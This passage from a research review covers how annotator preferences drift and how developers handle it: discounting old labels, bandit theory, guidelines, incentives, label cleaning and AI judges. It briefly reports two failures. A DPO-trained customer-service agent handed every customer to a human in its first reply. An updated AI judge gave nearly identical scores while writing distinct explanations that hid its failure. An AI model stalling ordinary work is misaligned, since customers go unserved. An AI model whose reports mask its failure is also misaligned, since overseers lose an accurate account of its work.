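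For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected repeated comparisons directly. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical kidney patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved several trade-offs.

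Changed answers alone could be random error, so the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the predictions of that person's models. The predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence that at least some people's standards moved. The models' error rates were also 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones, and those errors grew over time.

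Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to become less consistent without moving in any direction. Giving older labels less weight might help with the first group, whose later choices follow a different rule. If the second group's answers scatter around unchanging preferences, however, an old answer is as informative as a new one, and the developer should average as many of each person's answers as possible. Discounting both groups' labels by age would therefore fit the first group better but make estimates of the second group's preferences noisier.

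### How quickly can a learner follow a changing preference?

Theorists have studied this question in a simpler setting called a dueling bandit. A learner has K options, repeatedly picks two, and sees which one a person prefers. Its regret for one comparison is

½ · [P(best beats first pick) + P(best beats second pick) − 1]

where "best" means the best option at that moment. If the best option would beat each pick 60% of the time, the regret is 0.1. If the learner picks the best option twice, it is zero.

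Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that total regret over T comparisons can be held to about √(S·K·T), where K is the number of options and S is the number of stretches with stable preferences. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With ten options, 10,000 comparisons and four stretches, the formula gives about 630, or 0.06 per comparison, ignoring constants. Four times as many stretches would double this figure. When preferences change gradually, total regret grows with the cube root of the total amount of change.

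Their algorithm needs to know S in advance to reach this rate. Otherwise its guarantee grows in direct proportion to S, which doubles the figure in the example. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) notes that algorithms for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a score for each option, had already reached the best rate without knowing the number of changes.

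*ANACONDA* (2022) points out that if preferences can change without restriction, any learner may keep losing a fixed amount per comparison forever. But many changes don't affect which option is best. If the share of people who prefer short answers falls from 65% to 55%, short answers still win, and a learner that keeps choosing them loses nothing. If the share falls to 45%, long answers become the better choice. *ANACONDA* therefore counts changes in which option is best separately from all changes in preference, and the first count can be far smaller.

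Saha and Gupta's algorithm also shows that a learner must keep trying options that have lost, as well as forget old results. The algorithm raises the weight of options that win, but after every comparison it gives each option a small share of the total weight, so an option that lost badly still appears occasionally and can recover quickly if people come to like it. Iterated preference learning has no such step by default. If training has almost eliminated long answers from the policy's output, discounting old labels won't reveal that annotators would now prefer them. The developer would have to add some long answers to the comparisons, perhaps from an older version of the policy.

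The numbers in the bounds don't carry over to language models, which have far more possible answers than a bandit has options and can't try each one. The bounds still support the advice to find out how often preferences change before choosing how much to forget.

### Old labels for one stage, new labels for another

For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the labels but used mainly recent batches for DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) doesn't give changing preferences as a reason, but this difference in training data determines how such a change would affect the model.

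Meta first used the reward model for rejection sampling, typically from 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and then ran DPO on the recent labels. If annotators had changed their minds, their old preference would have shaped the examples the model was trained to imitate, and DPO would have had to undo the result.

In the earlier example, a reward model fitted to all ten rounds scores short answers higher. If the answers differ only in length, it picks a short one whenever there is one, and training the policy to imitate those picks might lead it to give 99 short answers for every long one. DPO on the last round's labels, with Meta's β of 0.1, would divide those odds by about seven if it reached its optimum. The policy would still give short answers 93% of the time, although 55% of annotators now prefer long ones. Real answers differ in many other ways, so length would seldom decide the pick and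 the effect would be weaker. The order of the stages still matters, and a developer who sees drift in its anchors should check the reward model before assuming that fresh DPO data will correct for the drift.

Meta had good reasons to keep the old labels. Most of what a reward model learns, such as preferring a correct sum to an incorrect one, doesn't go out of date. Discounting labels by age reduces the weight of these lasting preferences as much as that of fashions in layout. The developer could instead discount old labels only for the kinds of choice on which anchors have moved.

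### Recording the rule along with the label

Sometimes an old judgement conflicts with a new one because the rules have changed. Suppose a food-delivery company refunds cold meals on request in July, but requires a photograph from August. An agent that gave a refund without a photograph was right in July and wrong in August. Pooling these cases teaches the model a mix of the two policies, and discounting the older ones makes it slowly forget the first policy. But if each example includes the rule that applied at the time, the judgements don't conflict.

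*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop for a customer-service agent at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own in seven regions. Keeta's written procedures change often, and the agent receives the current one as part of its input. The loop looks for conversations that the agent handled badly and judges each by the procedure in force at the time. It cuts the conversation off at the agent's first wrong decision and adds a corrected version that follows the same procedure. Examples from replaced procedures stay in the training data unchanged, with the aim of teaching the model to follow whichever procedure it is given.

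The model makes a new decision at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the model receives the same input plus the diagnosis, the procedure and the correction, and training moves the original model's word probabilities towards the copy's.

An external AI model inspects the conversations, finds the causes and writes the corrections. Engineers repair faulty tools and procedures, and a person approves each release, but human annotators don't supply the training signal, so the loop avoids annotator drift. It does rely on the judgement of another AI system.

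Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The test had 559 cases, so the final figure is 11 failures. The share of cases that the agent resolved correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.4. Satisfaction among real customers is a more independent check. The first version's satisfaction rate was 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's in the same period. The last version's was 1.7 points above, but that lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

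These results show that the loop as a whole worked, but not that keeping old procedures in the data helped. Jiang and colleagues describe that benefit as "argued rather than measured". They tested every version only on the latest procedures, and had no comparison model trained without the old ones. They plan to test the idea by giving the model an old procedure and checking whether the model still follows it.

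Another of their experiments suggests that discarding old data and training on a small fresh batch is risky. They applied DPO to the same 280 corrections, starting from the fourth round's model. The resulting model began handing customers to a human in its first reply, and the share of simulated cases it passed fell from 95.2% to 15.1%. Training the model to imitate the corrections failed even sooner. The batch contained only corrected mistakes, so ordinary preference labels might be safer, but 280 examples did little to preserve everything else the model had learned.

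Preference learning could borrow the idea by recording which version of the guidelines each annotator followed and giving that information to the reward model. If new guidelines caused the fall from 65% to 45%, the reward model could learn both figures, using only the last 3,000 labels for the second. That matches the best row of the table, and the model can still use the older labels for everything the guidelines didn't change.

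This works only when someone can write down what changed. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference when Son and colleagues tried it. A model can follow a written procedure, but it can't work out what to do from time step 101, especially when no training example had that number. When people's tastes change without a new rule, the model may have to rely on their recent choices instead. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to new preferences from examples in its input, including how long people took to choose. A quick choice suggests a stronger preference than a slow one, a difference the label alone doesn't record. The method improved robustness on simulated and real human decisions.

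### Adapting to an expert whose accuracy changes

A person's recent record can also help a system decide when to rely on them. Mou and colleagues studied learning to defer, in which a system either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert. Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as constant, but theirs also uses when in the session a question arrives and whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

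They tested it on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of annotators 454, 1004 and 54. It raised overall accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points respectively over a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was then too uncertain to count as an improvement. On chest X-rays, with an expert who tired over the working day, average performance rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

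Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers worsened results by at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when an expert had a lapse that the training data hadn't included, so a developer would need both a typical fatigue curve and a way to detect exceptions.

The method doesn't apply directly to preference labels because it relies on each question having a fixed right answer. A developer could still use it for the parts of the labeling job that have known answers. For example, if an annotator misses planted false statements late in the day, their other labels from those hours probably deserve less weight.

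### Which date should count?

Every age discount assumes that the latest preference is the right one. Son and colleagues acknowledge this and connect it to Carroll and colleagues' question of whose preferences, and at what time, an AI system should serve. They chose the present, but they point out that the same loss could target another date by giving labels less weight the further they are from it in either direction. For example, a developer who thought that annotators had judged best in March could centre the weights on March.

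Recent labels are not necessarily better considered than old ones. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements people give during a conversation may mislead when the consequences appear later. Someone who rates financial advice today may change their mind after following it, so a year-old label that the annotator would still endorse may be a better guide than one from this morning.

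Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, and conclude that it depends on why the person changed. The reason can be hard to identify. Participants in their study who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what matters most in allocating a kidney, or they may have been bored by the fourth set of 60 cases.

The developer also can't tell from the labels and their dates what caused the fall from 65% to 45%. Annotators may have noticed in round eight that the short answers left out important warnings, in which case the developer should discount the first seven rounds. Or they may have grown tired and started choosing whichever answer looked more thorough, in which case the developer should discount the last three.

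## Can guidelines, incentives or AI judges keep labels consistent?

Discounting old labels repairs the data after preferences have changed. A developer can also try to prevent accidental changes with clearer rules, better checks, different pay or an AI judge. Most of these remedies affect both how consistent the labels are and which preferences they record.

### Writing the rules down

Suppose 60% of annotators think a chatbot should reassure a user who feels tired, and 40% think it should suggest a doctor. Two annotators chosen at random will then agree 52% of the time. The developer adds a rule that replies must mention a doctor whenever someone describes a symptom. If annotators follow it 95% of the time, their agreement rises to about 90%, and the reward model's score for the doctor reply goes from 0.4 points below the reassuring reply to 2.9 points above it. Whoever wrote the rule has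 settled the disagreement in favour of the minority, and the labels no longer show that it existed. That may be the right choice for medical advice, but the developer should first collect some labels without the rule to learn what it overrides.

Developers usually refine guidelines through pilot rounds. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, experts revised a draft guideline, and two annotators then independently labelled a pilot set. The team clarified the wording where the annotators disagreed and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. The two annotators reached 0.75 for logic and 0.71 for realism on a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Two new annotators reached 0.90 and 0.78 on 30 episodes, which suggests that the guideline worked for other people too, although the sample was small.

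Many guidelines have avoidable faults. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of AI models, cites an analysis of guidelines from major language-processing conferences. Of those guidelines, 77% had at least one of eight recurring problems, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear scales or missing edge cases.

Some standards are hard to write down. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to describe their criteria, then edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or they may have invented tidy reasons after scoring. The editing method may also be a poor way to teach a rule, because even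 the best imitation matched fewer than 40% of an expert's scores.

When guidelines change, a label's date doesn't reliably show which version the annotator followed. If a new version comes out on 1 June and a third of annotators keep using the old one for two weeks, the labels dated 8 June will be based on two versions. Annotation software can prevent this confusion by displaying the current rule and storing its version number with each label. The date is still useful because annotators' standards can change while the rule stays the same. With the date and version number, a developer can limit relabelling to the pairs a revision affects. If a new rule concerns drug doses, and 3% of 200,000 old pairs mention a dose, annotators need to revisit only 6,000.

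Meta chose to change its guidelines as little as possible. Nie and colleagues credit this for keeping successive batches compatible. As they added batches, the reward model's accuracy on all the data from finished conversations rose from 65.2% to 74.6%. They didn't test this explanation separately, and adding more data of the right kind could also have raised accuracy. The guidelines also weren't entirely fixed. Meta could have tested the explanation by giving some annotators frequently revised guidelines and comparing how well each group's batches combined.

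### Training annotators and checking their work

Even a stable guideline keeps labels consistent only if annotators interpret it the same way. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual practice when an annotator joins midway through a project. The newcomer labels a small set of documents that already have agreed answers. If the results are poor, the team retrains the newcomer or, preferably, clarifies the guideline.

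In a calibration session, annotators label the same items and then discuss their differences. This can greatly raise agreement, as it did among the researchers who compared summaries, but it can also spread one confident person's mistake to the whole group. Annotators should therefore record their own labels before the discussion, and the developer should keep those labels.

Adjudication sends disagreements to an expert. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, they disagree on 18% and make the same mistake on 1%. For 10,000 pairs, the developer pays for 20,000 labels and 1,800 expert rulings, and about 100 errors remain. Shared mistakes are much harder to catch. If both annotators prefer replies with plausible but broken web addresses, they agree, and the expert never sees the pair. The expert also needs to review a random sample of the pairs the annotators agreed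 on.

Items with known answers, often called golden questions, check individuals more cheaply. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that a good golden question looks like ordinary work and has an answer that people are nearly certain about. They used reward models to choose such questions from preference data. In a test on Prolific, the questions were a better measure of how carefully people worked than a standard survey check that tells people which option to click.

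Certainty matters because many preference questions have no correct answer. If 95% of careful annotators choose the same reply, fewer than ten questions will usually separate a careful annotator from one who guesses. If only 60% choose it, a careful annotator picks the other reply 40% of the time and a guesser 50%, so separating them with a 5% error rate takes about 265 questions. Grading annotators on such questions mostly penalizes them for holding the minority view. Using only clear questions avoids this, but it doesn't test how annotators handle the close pairs that make up a growing share of the work as the policy improves.

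### Paying for effort that nobody can see

An annotator who is paid by the label earns more by rushing, and the developer can't see how much thought went into each choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this with an economic model of an employer and a worker. The annotator gives a share η of the pairs full attention and chooses at random on the rest. More attention takes more effort. The company chooses a pay scheme, the annotator responds by choosing η, and the company can base pay only on checks of n labels. A label passes its check with probability

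(1 + c · η) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. If c is zero, careful and careless people pass equally often.

When an expert does the checking, c is the average of 4 · (p − ½) · (q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that the annotator and the expert prefer the first answer. If both are 70%, c is only 0.16, and a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while a guesser agrees 50% of the time. On three of four real datasets, reliably judging one annotator would take roughly 100 to 500 checked labels even under ideal conditions, and a company that could pay for that many expert checks might as well have the experts do the labelling.

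The alternative is to give the annotator some pairs twice. In this case c is 1 − δ, where δ is the share of pairs on which even an attentive person has no settled answer. If δ is 0.1, an attentive annotator gives the same label 95% of the time, whatever other people prefer. That value of δ may be optimistic, because participants in the kidney study changed up to a fifth of their repeated answers on average, which corresponds to a δ of up to 0.4 and a pass rate as low as 80%. Even then, repeating pairs would work much better than using the expert in this example.

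Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of paying. One gives a bonus to anyone who passes enough checks, and the other makes pay rise in proportion to the share passed. They measure how much the company loses compared with an ideal case in which it sees η directly. Leaving out constants,

loss with a bonus ≈ 1 / √(I · n · log n)

loss with proportional pay ≈ 1 / (I · n)

where I = c² / (1 − c²η²) is the information in one check. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to 44% of its former size with a bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay. No other scheme improves faster than proportional pay. The difference comes from luck. An annotator just above the bonus threshold can lose the whole bonus through one or two unlucky checks, and the company has to pay more to make that risk acceptable. Under proportional pay, one unlucky check costs very little.

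At an η of 0.9, one repeat carries as much information as about 90 of the expert checks above if δ is 0.1, and about 19 if δ is 0.4. These comparisons come from proofs and calculations based on a model in which careless people choose at random. But someone who always picks the longer reply, or copies the answer from the same AI model each time, passes every repeat with little effort.

Paying for consistency also gives annotators a reason not to change their minds. An annotator who learns to check doses, and so corrects an earlier label, loses money despite doing better work. The payment would also hide drift from anyone using the repeated items to measure it. A developer could base pay on items repeated within a single session, when learning is less likely, and measure drift with unpaid repeats weeks apart.

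### Removing suspicious labels

After annotators have finished, cleaning software looks for labels that seem wrong and either deletes them or swaps the winner and loser. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods use a language model to score the two answers, some use reward models, and some use rules of thumb based on features such as the prompt's complexity.

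The most consistent method used six public reward models and deleted a pair if more than half of the models preferred the rejected answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO on the remaining pairs got a higher average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets. The gain ranged from 0.14 points on UltraFeedback to 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Swapping the same labels on PKU-SafeRLHF lowered the score from 6.3 to 3.2. Deletion probably worked better because many of the suspicious pairs had a vague prompt or two bad answers, so neither order was worth learning. For methods that delete a chosen share of the data, 20–30% was usually best, though the results varied a lot between datasets.

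Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data has no ground-truth labels, so they couldn't count how many of the deleted labels were wrong. They measured success with another reward model and with GPT-4o, which may favor the same responses as the models that cleaned the data.

Cleaning is riskier in a repeated loop, because a reward model trained on old preferences flags new ones as mistakes. In the earlier example, annotators' preference for short answers fell from 65% to 45%, so the newest 1,000 labels contain 450 votes for short answers and 550 for long ones. If an old reward model deletes 300 of the votes for long answers, short answers win 64% of the remaining votes, which reverses nearly all of the change. A developer should test a filter on recent labels that annotators have confirmed, and see which kinds of answer lose the most votes.

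### Letting an AI model judge

A developer can also give the written guidelines to a language model and ask it to choose the better answer, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. An AI judge costs far less than a person and doesn't tire. If it sees each pair in a fresh conversation, earlier pairs can't affect its standards. It can also relabel an entire archive after a rule changes, which few companies could afford to have people do.

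AI judges agree with one another more often than people do. In *TaP* (2025), different models gave the same label to over 90% of 300 pairs and agreed with human annotators at least about 80% of the time. Models may agree this often partly because they share biases.

Recent comparisons of AI judges with experts are favourable. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compares labels for how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared the models' rankings with the average rating of two human reviewers, using a third human reviewer of the same papers as the benchmark.

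| AI judge | Task | Judge's match with experts | Experts' match with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Score research ideas | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Classify what happens to a disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rank 99 conference papers | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Rank 119 conference papers | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The second row gives κ and the others give correlations. The leads in the last two rows are uncertain because both 95% intervals just include zero. Results also depend on the model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons, while Claude-4-Sonnet did so on 50%.

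Agreement between experts doesn't limit how well an AI judge can do, although *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) calls human agreement a "ceiling" and concludes from earlier research that good AI judges are at or above it. If each expert's score were a shared view plus independent random error, and two experts correlated at 0.57, a judge whose scores matched the shared view exactly would correlate with each of them at √0.57, or about 0.75. GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 makes it about as good as one more expert, with room to improve. It matched the experts less well on soundness, which they also agreed on least.

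AI judges have biases too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the order and length of answers swayed stronger judges less, but still affected them. Asking the same judge repeatedly added little information when its errors were correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, ten votes carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

Judges can also contradict themselves. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models compare four answers to each prompt in pairs and counted how often the results formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles appeared for 5.0% of prompts with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% for a judge that picks every winner at random. A more accurate model could still produce more cycles than a less accurate one. Their filter finds a single ranking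 that fits most of the comparisons and drops the ones that contradict it. Policies trained with this filter had the best average rank across several tests, although some of the leads were within the margin of error.

The filter can't correct a consistent bias, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. Using it on pooled human votes without further checks would also be a mistake, because majority voting can produce a cycle even when every person is consistent. This happens, for example, when three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

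### When the judge gets an update

An AI judge replaces gradual human drift with sudden changes between versions. Guo gave the same conference papers to earlier and later versions of two model families. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and by 53 for Gemini. Even when the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of one set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

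The later version's stricter standard may partly be an improvement. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those from Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another AI model checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. So the later version seems to have found more real faults, as an experienced annotator might.

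For preference labels, a change in ranking order matters more than a general rise in strictness. Rankings from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 correlated at 0.73, whereas repeated runs of a single version correlated at 0.87 and 0.94.

Newer judges aren't always stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking, found a change in severity in all five updates it examined, with no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

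- If scores move up or down but the order stays the same, the developer can recalibrate them.
- If the order changes, the new judge must score the old items again.
- If the judge stops telling items apart, the developer shouldn't use it for that task.

The third happened when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 and gave 93% of research proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each, so a reader who checked only the explanations would have missed the problem. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on anchor items before relying on it.

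A developer can avoid updates to an AI judge by keeping one version, at least if it has its own copy of the model, but some random variation remains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that fixed versions of Claude Sonnet gave different judgments between runs, sometimes enough to change which system came first on a benchmark. A fixed judge will also eventually have to assess answers from a policy more capable than itself.

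### What users notice and judges miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether AI judges recognise the improvements that users ask for. They had a model plant errors in strong answers to 500 hard questions. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, so that, for example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without simulated feedback that explained the fix. The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

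The last column of the table covers only cases where the model fixed the problem with feedback but not without it. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw both revisions and should always have chosen the one made with feedback.

| Model and problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
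| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so not every miss was a choice of the faulty answer. When it compared the original answers with versions that differed only in the planted errors, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse when the two revisions also differed in style and layout.

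Models were also worse at judging answers to problems they couldn't solve. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback. An AI judge is therefore least reliable on the answers its policy could learn the most from, especially if the two models have similar abilities.

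The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. Another AI check decided whether each revision had solved the problem, and its agreement with a human annotator (κ) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The researchers also removed feedback that reflected personal taste, and they used feedback to revise answers, not to train a model. The results also don't show that paid annotators would do better than the AI. In a small trial, people found the long, technical comparisons very difficult. The person who asked the question had an advantage over both the AI and paid annotators, because they knew what they needed and had often tried the answer.

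### How much should people still label?

For ordinary comparisons, there is a strong case for replacing most human labels with an AI judge's. A good judge's labels match experts' labels about as often as experts' labels match one another, and the judge doesn't get tired and start skimming long answers. Many human labels come from people who are tired, new to the task, or secretly using a language model. A developer who openly uses an AI judge at least knows which model produced the labels and can run it again.

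The argument for keeping people in every round is that a judge can't learn from fixed instructions how people's expectations change. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites research that calls for continued human involvement for this reason. If people come to dislike a phrase that chatbots overuse, a judge fitted to last year's labels will keep rewarding it. Its labels will stay consistent but match people's preferences less and less. Checking whether an updated judge has improved also requires human labels, and Guo recommends checking score thresholds against human decisions for every new version.

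These arguments support using far fewer human labels, but not eliminating them. Mixed schemes try to use people where they add most. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, people verified a core set of labels. AI judges then labelled further pairs using the annotators' guideline and up to eight similar examples from the verified set. These examples convey some of the judgement that people can't put into a rule, but they need replacing when preferences change.

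Other schemes send people only the uncertain cases. Suppose two AI judges label 10,000 pairs and disagree on 1,500. The developer sends those to annotators, along with a random 5% of the other 8,500, which makes 1,925 human labels in all. If people reject 10% of the labels on which the judges agreed, the random sample will contain about 42 rejected labels, and the developer can estimate the rejection rate to within about three percentage points. Without the sample, the developer would see none of the roughly 850 labels that people would reject. High-stakes requests, such as questions about drug doses, can go to an expert even when the judges agree.

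The random sample also protects annotators' standards. People who see only disputed pairs no longer see the usual mix of answers, and the experiments with dots and research proposals suggest that this could shift the standards they apply. Agreement among annotators would also appear to fall sharply, simply because AI judges had labeled the easy pairs.
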